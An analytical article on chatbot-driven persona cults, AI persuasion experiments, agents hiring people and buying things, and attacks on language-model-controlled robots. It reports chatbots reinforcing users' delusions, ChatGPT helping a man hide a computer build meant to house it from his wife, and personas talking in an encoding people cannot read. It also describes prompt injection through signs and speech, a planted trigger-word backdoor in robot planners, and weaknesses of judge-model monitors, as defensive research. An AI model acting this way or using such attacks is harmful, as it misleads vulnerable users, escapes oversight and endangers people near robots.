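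Lopez describes stages that follow the calendar of 2025. In April, users, nearly all of them on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, announced that they had "awakened" an AI. Some had started with a "seed", a short prompt written to bring out such a persona. In May, they began posting on the persona's behalf, often with a long manifesto about its consciousness, and gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests. By June, user and persona had a joint project, such as spreading seeds and spores, opening an online forum, or campaigning for AI rights. Many of the texts focused on spirals and recursion, and Lopez calls the quasi-religious outlook behind them "Spiralism".

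In July, some accounts posted almost nothing written by a human. Personas held long exchanges with each other while their users copied the messages across, and at least one pair switched to an encoding that people cannot read without converting it. She calls the August phase "recovery". OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, many users grieved for it, and the company restored it within days after a campaign.

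This is a composite portrait. Lopez writes that the timing varied and that she arranged some of the stages for the sake of the narrative, so it shouldn't be taken as a typical user's experience. Her evidence about when cases appeared is more useful. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. She therefore suspects a March 27 update to GPT-4o more than the memory feature that arrived on April 10, although users credited memory.

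She also lists factors that seemed to predict involvement: psychedelics or heavy cannabis use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. She had no comparison group of other Reddit users, so these are only impressions. She thinks psychosis is the exception and some cases are benign.

The number of people affected is uncertain. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, a blog post based on reporting by The Verge, writes that many of the accounts drew little or no response. The cases could be 10,000 people with severe delusions or many people posting odd poetry, and the harm would be very different.

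### Parasites, role-play or reflection

Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they harm users by strengthening their false beliefs, and the users then spread material that produces more such personas. A parasite doesn't need to intend anything, so the label doesn't imply that the chatbot is scheming. She thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without a plan, through human-like personas that mostly mean no harm.

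The most developed objection in the comments on Lopez's post is that she examined the texts but ignored what their readers believed. On this view, someone who thinks a sentient being is in distress will naturally try to help, so posting its manifesto is misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite when its host means well, and that chatbots also inflated users' sense of their own importance. Another commenter doubted that chatbots had caused this, since the people in cases the commenter had seen already thought of themselves as unrecognised geniuses.

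Psychiatric research lends some support to this last point. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes how researchers at King's College London and their colleagues reviewed 17 reported cases. The review's lead author, psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, says chatbots mirror a user's beliefs and build on them with little disagreement, producing "a sort of echo chamber for one".

James prefers a third explanation, that an early conversation about AI becoming sentient led ChatGPT to start role-playing without his realising it. Some of Lopez's commenters likewise traced the personas' language to internet horror fiction, which is plentiful in models' training data.

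Reflection alone can't explain the spirals, because users with very different interests ended up with the same symbols and vocabulary. Some were upset to find strangers publishing what they had taken for their own insights. Lopez treats this convergence as possible evidence of what the models want. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of these users were talking to GPT-4o, and a single model can be expected to repeat the same themes across conversations. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o introduced the themes to users who were ready to believe them.

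The parasite theory helps explain the personas only if the seeds play a substantial part in producing them. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. She doesn't report how often an ordinary mystical question does the same. One commenter suggested that the tendency might already exist in each model and that a seed merely triggers it. If so, very little passes from one conversation to the next.

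*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, tries to make the theory testable. It argues that the parasite is the spreading pattern of text and the persona is only a symptom, so a persona could be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it did damage. If that is right, distinct strains should appear, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on public forums. The essay accepts that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. No one seems to have checked this systematically. Loupia's article, from August 2026, still describes one belief centred on AI consciousness and rights, which is weak evidence against the prediction because the article relies on Lopez's figures from the year before.

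### Whether a chatbot has asked for a server

One commenter found it strange that the personas worked so hard to spread text but weren't yet doing anything that would amount to a real escape, such as telling their users to set up a cloud server running Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Lopez replied that she hadn't seen this happen but wouldn't be very surprised if it had. She had seen nobody using Llama models at all and suspected that they were too weak.

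James had already bought his computer by then. ChatGPT had helped him choose equipment for a machine meant to house it, written the commands, and helped him hide the project from his wife. The commenter may still have been right in a narrow sense, because in the published quotations the decision to free the chatbot is James's, and nothing shows ChatGPT raising the idea first. The full logs could settle who raised it. The distinction matters less than it may seem to anyone worried about robots, because a chatbot that doesn't suggest getting a body could still help a user who has decided to provide one.

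Lopez's method would also probably have missed James. She looked for people who posted constantly about their AI, and he was running what he called a "top secret mission". The absence of home servers from her sample is therefore weak evidence of how many people have tried to build one.

His case fits the role-play and reflection accounts better than the parasitic one. He started the discussion of AI's future himself, and neither interview mentions seeds, manifestos or attempts to convert anyone. But the timing matches Lopez's, with a change in May and a project by June.

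### Cases since then

There appears to be no published case from 2026 in which a chatbot led someone to buy a robot, or a computer to run the chatbot on. Brinsa mentions people who built custom bots to sustain Spiralism, but building such bots normally requires no new hardware.

Other people have spent far more than James on a chatbot's behalf. index.vn, a weak source, reports that Dennis Biesma, an IT worker of 20 years, became convinced that a chatbot he called Eva was conscious and that they should found a company together. He paid developers €120 an hour, and the outlet puts his losses at €100,000. He paid for labor rather than machines, but that sum would have bought several of UBTECH's U1 humanoids. James's $900 was more than a fifth of the current starting price of a Unitree R1.

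Court cases may reveal more purchases. *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by Tech Justice Law, which represents Joe Ceccanti's widow, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that he had "broken math and physics" and that the exchanges turned to AI deities before his death. The page mentions no hardware. In February 2026, her suit joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, where the parties may have to produce complete chat logs.

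The absence of reports is only modestly reassuring. Reporters learned about James because he recovered, joined a support group and agreed to talk, so similar cases could go unreported. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which NPR calculates is about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused those signs, and most of those people presumably never consider buying a machine.

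## Experiments on how readily people do what a language model asks

Gavalas and James each talked with a chatbot for weeks before acting. Their cases show how far one person can go, but not how often people do what a language model asks. Experiments can measure how often they do, at least for small requests. Researchers usually randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a control group, then count how many in each group take some action.

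Actions matter more than opinions here, because a person could decide that a chatbot deserves a body and never spend money on one. Most research on persuasion by chatbots has measured only opinions. For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large study later published in *Science*, found that conversations packed with facts changed opinions most. Several newer experiments also measured what people did.

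### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in total. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign a real petition about an issue such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates, and they could give up at any point.

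The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). The second experiment used some newer models, but it also used different prompts and a few different petitions, so the increase can't be attributed to the newer models alone.

Success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign, although it still added 16.2 points. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, but with so few data points the true correlation could still be about 0.5. The results suggest that opinion studies are a poor guide to action,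 but they don't show that opinions and actions are unrelated.

The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. It may be easier for a model to get someone to act on a view they already hold than to give them a new one. James partly fits this pattern, since he was wondering whether an AI could be sentient before he decided to free one.

### Giving up money

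*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, with 18 professional fundraisers. Each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the same charity for seven years, but they had to type and were presumably more used to talking to people face to face.

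The same paper includes experiments on political opinions, which suggest that the model's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants mostly could not tell which of its claims were false. A model that speaks through a robot would probably lose some of the advantage of long, fast replies, because people can't listen as fast as they can skim.

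These effects faded. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of the earlier conversation. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after typically ten months. This is mildly reassuring about any plan that takes a long time, such as ordering a robot and waiting for delivery. But these participants had one short conversation about each subject, whereas Gavalas and James kept going back to the same chatbot.

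*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of manipulation, meaning influence that works by getting around a person's reasoning. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They told the model to use manipulative tactics with some participants, and gave it a hidden goal with others without telling it to manipulate anyone. The control group read cards that argued one side of the same question.

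The participants then decided whether to commit part of a small bonus, which they could invest in a fund, donate to a campaign group or spend on a trial of a food supplement, depending on the experiment. The researchers had invented the funds, groups and supplements, but participants didn't know that when they chose. The investment experiment was the only one in which the model got significantly more people to commit money than the cards did. Because the cards were also meant to persuade, they are a tougher comparison than a chat about recycling, so these results do not contradict the much larger effect on donations to Save the Children.

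In the public policy experiments, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or acted. A safety test that only counts manipulative sentences could therefore miss a model that persuades people without them.

This is roughly the kind of test that Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said Google had not run on Gemini 2.5, the model Gavalas used. The test covers investment, health and public policy. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing, and those are much closer to what Gavalas was talking about.

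### Choosing a product and paying for it

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a free book from a real catalogue, after secretly labelling a fifth of the books as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did.

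Warning participants did little to prevent this. When the researchers told them that the chatbot would promote some books and clearly marked which ones, 55.5% still chose a promoted book, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its promotion, the share fell to 40.7%, but hardly anyone could identify the books it was promoting.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Only about 35% kept the book, and the chatbot's persuasion made no significant difference to that share. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. Salvi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of real conviction, because people whom the chatbot had steered were as attached to their books as anyone else. That is fair, but the chatbot changed which free book people took without making them noticeably more willing to give up $1 to keep it.

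The donation experiment gave a different result, perhaps because its model asked for money directly. In the book experiment, nobody had told the chatbot to talk people out of taking the dollar.

### Requests that rest on a lie

In all these studies, the participants had agreed to talk to someone or something on a research platform. Phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that poses as a legitimate one, is closer to how a stranger would make contact. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 108 older volunteers in California one to three phishing emails each, all written by language models. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

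The emails clearly caused the clicks, but the study had no control group and no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show that AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they were taking part in a study about email, and Heiding and Lermen think this made them more careful than usual. The researchers call the 12 people who opened a web page "compromised", but that may be too strong, because some of them might have stopped as soon as a page asked for a password or card number.

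*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested requests made after some trust had formed, in the setting of romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship with someone and then draws them into a fake investment. In these conversations, 46% of participants complied with a request from a language model, compared with 18% for a human operator. Participants also trusted the model more. The comparison doesn't show how many people would have complied with the same request from a stranger, so it can't separate the effect of the relationship from the ease of the task. It suggests that criminals would lose little by using language models to replace the people who now write these messages, many of whom work under coercion.

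### What the phishing result would mean for 10,000 people

The 12 clicks came from 108 people, so the rate per person was 11.1%. At that rate, about 1,100 of 10,000 similar people would click if they received the same mix of emails. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from about 650 to 1,840.

The rate per email is lower, about 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails), because most people received more than one. At that rate, sending one email to each of 10,000 people would produce roughly 450 clicks. Both figures are correct, but a headline with only the 11% figure makes one email seem more than twice as effective as it was.

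The petition result cannot be scaled up in the same way, because the researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation. Among 10,000 people who did so, an increase of 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points would mean roughly 1,300 to 2,000 extra signatures. Most people who receive an unexpected message from a stranger will not spend seven minutes on it, so contacting 10,000 people would produce far fewer signatures.

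### Why a robot should be much harder to sell

None of these experiments asked anyone to buy, modify or connect a robot, so what follows is inference.

The cheapest Unitree R1 costs about $4,300, and a request to spend that much should succeed far less often than a request for a click. The book experiment offers slight evidence for this, since raising the cash alternative from $1 to $2 made nearly everyone give up the book. Hackenburg and colleagues note that signing a petition and donating small sums require relatively little of people, and say that research still needs to test higher stakes.

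An expensive purchase also takes several steps, and people drop out at each one. Suppose that one in ten of the 1,100 people who clicked replied to a further message, one in ten of those kept talking for weeks, and one in ten of those bought a robot. That would leave about one buyer from the original 10,000 people. These three rates don't come from any study and only illustrate how quickly the numbers shrink.

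Large payments also give other people a chance to step in, whereas a bank can't stop somebody from signing a petition. One of the volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

People should be even less likely to comply with a request to break the law, because it exposes them to arrest and is a fairly obvious sign that something is wrong. Researchers can't ethically ask participants to steal a machine, so there may never be a good measurement of this. They could measure some earlier steps, such as whether people will install software on a device they own because a chatbot recommends it.

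The large sums that fraudsters obtain are a serious argument on the other side. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures in which more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. That is an average of about $33,000 each, more than seven times the price of an R1. A few enormous losses probably pull up the average, but some people clearly will hand over far more than the price of a robot.

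Fraudsters can also contact a great many people and concentrate on the few who respond, and a language model makes each extra conversation cheap. An experiment on the general public will mostly miss those few. If one person in 10,000 would buy a robot because a model asked, the roughly 6,700 participants who talked to the model in the Google DeepMind study would, on average, include fewer than one such person. A rate too low for any of these experiments to detect could still produce cases among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots every week.

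The laboratory rates probably far overestimate how often a random stranger would agree to a demanding request, but they may well be too low for a person who has trusted a chatbot for weeks and already half believes its story.

### Paying people instead

An AI agent that needs someone to do a physical task can offer them money instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for errands, opened in early February 2026. By July, more than 776,000 people had signed up to work, according to the platform's own count, reported in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

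There was much less work than that number suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on the site on February 20. Some listings were for hundreds of workers, and the total was 12,049 places. Requesters had filled 0.8% of these, according to the paper's breakdown by type of account, though 295 places seem to have been filled, based on another passage, which would be 2.4%. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

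The low numbers reflect a shortage of real jobs more than any reluctance to work for a machine. A typical listing drew 29 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Someone who wants a small task done may therefore not have to pay for it.

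Only about a third of the listings (32.7%) came through channels meant for software, and people can use those channels too, so agents did not post most of the listings either. By May 31 the site had more listings, but over half of those YeckehZaare (2026) retrieved for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* were already cancelled. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 real requests, of which 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 account names. Two rival sites were almost empty.

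Three quarters of the agent-labelled listings asked for something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled human. This is consistent with agents hiring people for things agents can't do themselves. But a few accounts could easily have produced the difference, the labels are unverified, and a listing doesn't show that anyone did the work.

One listing in the February data does concern a robot. An account connected through an agent channel offered $90 for the design of a companion robot's shell, including dimensions and holes for a camera, and explained, "I need a body." The listing received 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think an agent probably wrote it on its own, because the account posted in quick bursts and the specifications were so detailed. That evidence is weak, because a person could have told an agent to write the listing as a joke or for a hobby project,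 and anyone ordering a part would supply detailed specifications. The request was also only for a design, not a working robot.

RentAHuman's other links with robotics are more ordinary. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company describes hiring people to record household chores as training data for robots. It also describes an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

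James had to believe that ChatGPT was conscious before he would buy it a computer, but someone paid $25 to collect a parcel needs no opinion about who wants it, and may not even know that an agent is involved. In February, the site's own data labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that used a software channel. Even so, hiring someone this way is social engineering only if the requester hides a purpose that would have made the worker refuse.

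### Agents that can buy things

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, work across a user's apps and can start tasks without a prompt. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot make purchases with a payment token instead of the user's card details (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). At launch, it was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

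On December 2, OpenAI made its Dots agents available to many more people by opening them to subscribers on its $20-a-month Plus plan, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that this applies worldwide. These subscribers' agents may not all be able to spend money through the wallet, though.

For now, a Dot can't use the wallet to order a $4,300 robot on its own. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. Some retailers ban agents. But Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

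The approval step should work well when an agent has misunderstood its instructions or an outsider has tricked it into ordering something. It is much weaker when the agent has persuaded its own user. In the shopping experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people a chatbot was steering noticed any bias, and someone who notices nothing wrong will normally approve the purchase.

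## Connecting language models to robots, and how such robots are misled

A robot's buyer must connect it to a language model before the model can move it. Until recently, this was work for engineers. Anthropic ran two experiments with a robot dog to measure how much of this work a model can do. In the first, people used Anthropic's model Claude as an assistant, and in the second, Claude worked almost alone.

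### Eight beginners and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest in August 2025 between two randomly assigned teams, each made up of four of the company's researchers and engineers. None of them had much experience with robots. Both teams had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude.

They began with the maker's handheld controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, the robot had to find the ball and bring it back without anyone steering.

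The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself, though the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably narrowed the measured gap. Once connected, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster, but the program showed only occasional still pictures, while the other team had live video.

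A member of the Claude team also built a controller that let people tell the robot dog in plain language to walk forward or do push-ups.

At one point, the Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Anthropic attributes the near-collision, which involved no deception, to a human arithmetic error.

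The experiment was very small, with two teams working for one day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic expects people less used to AI to gain less from it. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a complete novice could do.

### The same tasks with almost no people

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone in a sequel with the same main title, *Project Fetch*. The best Claude model of August 2025 had failed at them without help because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had managed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

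A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved Claude's commands and told Claude when to start the next task. Claude's times varied little over three trials. It still could not fetch the ball, because it could place the robot behind the ball but could not correct its pushes quickly enough to bring the ball back. People using a controller learned to do this after some practice. The tasks also left out the hardest part of robotics, since the robot dog could already walk.

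This means a misled owner would have to do less. James copied ChatGPT's commands into his computer one after another for weeks. The researcher with the robot dog only had to attach a laptop running Claude Code, which anyone can buy, and keep clicking "approve". If the maker lets customers program the robot, technical difficulty is now a weak barrier.

Models can also fly drones, though less reliably. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether 15 models from three developers could use a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, split the job into five parts and set a standard for each by having its own staff solve it with help from coding agents.

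The best model, Claude Fable 5, could beat that standard on four of the five parts, but on average it did so on only three. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's program did. It was bad at working out the shape of the rooms, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The test used slow flight in a single office with few people, so it is weak evidence about streets or crowds. It does suggest that, for now, anyone connecting a general-purpose model to a drone should worry about plain mistakes at least as much as deception.

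### From words to motion

*AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026, Popular Science) describes how a robot handles a request to bring an apple to a cutting board and cut it. The planner, a language model, turns the request into a list of six steps, from finding the apple to cutting it. A separate program, the controller, carries out each step by working out where the arm has to go and sending instructions to the motors. The controller has no information about why a step is on the list, so it carries out a harmful step the same way as a useful one.

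Some robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and words directly into movements. This can be faster, but there may be no written plan for a person or another program to check.

### Where false instructions get in

A planner feeds its owner's request, its maker's rules and its sensor data into the same model, which has to infer which words are orders and which are just part of the surroundings. People make this distinction without thinking, for example when they see a door marked "push" in a photograph. Language models make it less reliably, and prompt injection exploits this weakness.

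UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes how someone can mislead a robot by placing text on signs, posters or objects for its camera to read. The computer scientists Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie led the work, which the university calls the first academic study of such attacks on machines that act in the physical world.

Other sensors can carry false instructions too. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) studied instructions that reached a robot through text seen by its camera, through speech and through lidar data. It tested five language models and ran each variant of the attack 100 times. Lidar measures distances and picks up no words, so the weak point is presumably the software that passes its readings to the model.

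A demonstration in Taiwan shows how much such an attack can depend on how someone set up the robot. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, researchers from VicOne, a car and robot security company, trained a robot dog's model to take a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape when it saw a smiling woman. When they put a printed flyer in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. VicOne had taught the dog that pose, and the dog made it at a picture, although the headline describes a flyer making a robot throw punches. The demonstration is good evidence that printed words can override an image, but it does little to show that a stranger with a flyer could get a household robot to hit someone.

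False instructions can also enter before the robot is switched on, through the data used to train or adapt its planner. An intruder who can send commands straight to the controller doesn't need to mislead the model. Prompt injection can also lead to that kind of access. In the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report getting root access to Unitree robots partly through the robots' own AI agent.

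### Erbai and the showroom robots

The best-known story of a robot being talked into something comes from a video that spread in 2024. In it, a small robot called Erbai rolls up to a group of larger robots in a Shanghai showroom at night, asks whether they are working overtime, invites them home, and leads them out.

Press reports at the time treated the incident as a kidnapping, and many viewers assumed it was a hoax. Erbai's maker, a company in Hangzhou, said that the incident was a test and that the Shanghai company responsible for the larger robots had agreed to it beforehand. The makers said that staff had prepared some of the basic commands, including the one to go home, and that the rest of the exchange was unscripted.

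So the robots' departure was at least partly arranged. The makers' account doesn't settle whether the larger robots used a language model to evaluate Erbai's invitation or simply responded to a built-in voice command for leaving. The second explanation is simpler and fits everything in the video. If it is right, the larger robots obeyed a voice without checking whose it was, a fairly ordinary weakness that a person or a loudspeaker could have exploited in the same way.

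The Erbai incident is therefore weak evidence that one AI can persuade another to abandon its job, and better evidence that people quickly assume persuasion when they see machines exchange sentences.

### The robot dog at Black Hat

In August 2026, at the security conference Black Hat USA, the team BT6 demonstrated prompt injection against Unitree's Go2, a robot dog that people can buy. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team combined the dog with two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for helping robots reason about their surroundings. The attacks used only the dog's standard camera and microphone. BT6 did not need to break into the controller, steal a password or change the firmware.

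In one test, the microphone picked up phrases spoken nearby, and the model treated them as part of its instructions and could switch to more aggressive behaviour. In another, the camera read a printed code containing an instruction, and the robot dog's behaviour toward people changed markedly. The team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the signal, which helps show whether the signal caused the change.

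BT6 sorted the failures into three kinds:

- The robot moves in a way that conflicts with its task or its safety rules because of an instruction from outside.
- The attacker's material in effect replaces the operator as the source of commands.
- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier.

The last kind is probably the most serious for an owner. Most people would expect to control a misbehaving robot by telling it to stop, but that might not work if the robot has already accepted a reason to ignore them. A physical switch or power button does not have this problem.

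Antipov's headline refers to the dog attacking a person, but his article describes a planned demonstration and mentions no injuries. It also gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often the attacks worked. The results depend on the Gemini models as well as the dog, so a Go2 running different software might behave differently. Researchers had already described the general idea of attacking a machine through what it sees, but BT6 made it work on a commercial robot with its standard sensors.

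### A trigger hidden in the planner

All of these attacks feed misleading input to a model that has not been tampered with. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York instead tampered with the planner itself before anyone used it. In *MuTRAP*, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the planner. It behaves normally until a request contains a particular trigger word, and then produces a harmful plan that the attacker chose in advance.

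In this common setup, a large general-purpose model runs on a server, and each kind of robot has a small set of extra parameters that adapts the model to its work, such as kitchen chores. The backdoor is only in those extra parameters, so a company that checked only the large model would miss it.

The researchers tried this on seven openly available models, ranging from under one billion to eight billion weights. When a request contained a trigger, the attack's success rate was between 97.3% and 100%, counting a plan with two of the three target steps as two thirds of a success. Even at the lowest rate, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps, so this partial credit hardly changes the result.

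Requests without a trigger almost never led to a harmful step. The altered planners also did ordinary chores in a simulated home about as well as clean ones. With Llama-2-7B, for example, the average success rate on six chores was 68.8% before the attack and 70.7% after it. Success rates on individual chores rose or fell considerably, but the clean planners were erratic too. An owner who tried out a robot with a tampered planner would be unlikely to notice the tampering.

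A household would soon discover a backdoor that often went off by accident. When the researchers planted ten triggers picked without their own selection method, unrelated words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of tests. With their method, the figure was 2.5%, so a household might never discover the backdoor.

They also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it adds little evidence beyond the success rates, because a controller will usually carry out any plan that is physically possible.

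The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to supply the training data for the extra numbers or take part in the training. The paper lists the large model's weights among the things the attacker can access at that stage. Outsiders don't have the weights of leading closed models, and the researchers didn't test any of those models. Somebody must also get the trigger word into a request later. A dishonest supplier could tamper with the training, and perhaps persuade an owner to use the trigger word by presenting it as a harmless feature. There is no published case of this.

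### A second model that reads the plan

Several of the same researchers developed a defence in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model as a judge that reads the planner's list of steps and can halt the robot.

Judging a plan is hard because a home contains hundreds of objects, most of them irrelevant, and because the harmful steps may be far apart. Pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup to a table and serving coffee in it are alarming only in combination. PROTEA therefore removes every object the plan does not involve from its description of the home, then goes through the plan one action at a time. If the judge accepts an action, PROTEA updates the description, for example by recording that the cup now contains bleach, and shows it to the judge with the next action.

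To test this, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and inserted 91 harmful behaviours they wrote by hand, such as starting a fire or throwing away someone's phone. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with the simplest alternative, showing the judge the whole plan at once.

For three of the six models they tried as judges, the simple method was better:

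| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Warnings that were correct, whole plan at once | Warnings that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans with these judges, but it raised many more false alarms. Because the judges looked at single steps, they flagged actions that weren't dangerous, such as walking toward a bin or wastefully throwing away clean towels.

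The other three judges did badly when they saw the whole plan. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, caught only 50.7% of the harmful plans, and Mixtral-8x22B caught 53.2%. PROTEA helped these models considerably, especially when the harmful steps were far apart. The researchers reasonably conclude that the best method depends on the judge. None of the six was a leading model even when the paper came out in January 2026, and a stronger judge might well improve both methods.

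False alarms would matter more in a home than these figures suggest, because nearly every plan in a home is harmless. Suppose a robot makes 20 plans a day and the judge wrongly stops one harmless plan in a hundred. The owner would get a false alarm about every five days and perhaps never a real one, so many people would switch the judge off.

All six judges had the most trouble with plans that got rid of keys, wallets or phones. Throwing something away is a normal chore, and whether it does harm depends on what the item is worth to someone. A thief or stalker who misled a household robot might want this kind of ordinary-looking action.

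The researchers did not test PROTEA on plans from their own backdoored planners. It would probably catch the plan from the toy-knife demonstration, which is short and openly violent. Its judge also reads the planned actions and not the owner's request, so a hidden trigger word in the request would never reach it. But PROTEA depends on the judge being trustworthy, and a supplier that adapted both the planner and the judge could have tampered with both.

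### How far a misled robot resembles a misled person

Some of these attacks resemble phone scams. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, made robots stop working by playing them false safety warnings only a few words long. The attack exploited the models' caution, much as a caller who invents a relative's accident exploits the victim's concern.

Steinberg and Gal tried seven defences that only gave the model extra instructions, and found that such defences involve a trade-off. This is unsurprising, since a robot told to distrust shouted warnings may also ignore a real one. Banks and families face much the same problem when they teach people to be suspicious of urgent calls.

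Gavalas fitted the missing truck into the story he already believed. Similarly, earlier input could change how BT6's robot dog interpreted its operator's later commands.

The comparison fails in several places, though. Gavalas and James talked with a chatbot for weeks and had reasons, however bad, for what they did, while a robot's model may be misled by a single sign or sentence. A hidden trigger offers no reason to act, so MuTRAP is closer to tampering than to persuasion.

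People also differ from each other more than copies of a model do. A fraudster who sends phishing emails can't know in advance who will click. Robots that run the same model and software are likely to share the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on thousands. A shared weakness is worse for the public than a weakness in one person, but it is also easier to study and fix. Dorzhiev could repeat each attack 100 times under the same conditions, and a maker that finds a fix can send it to every robot at once.

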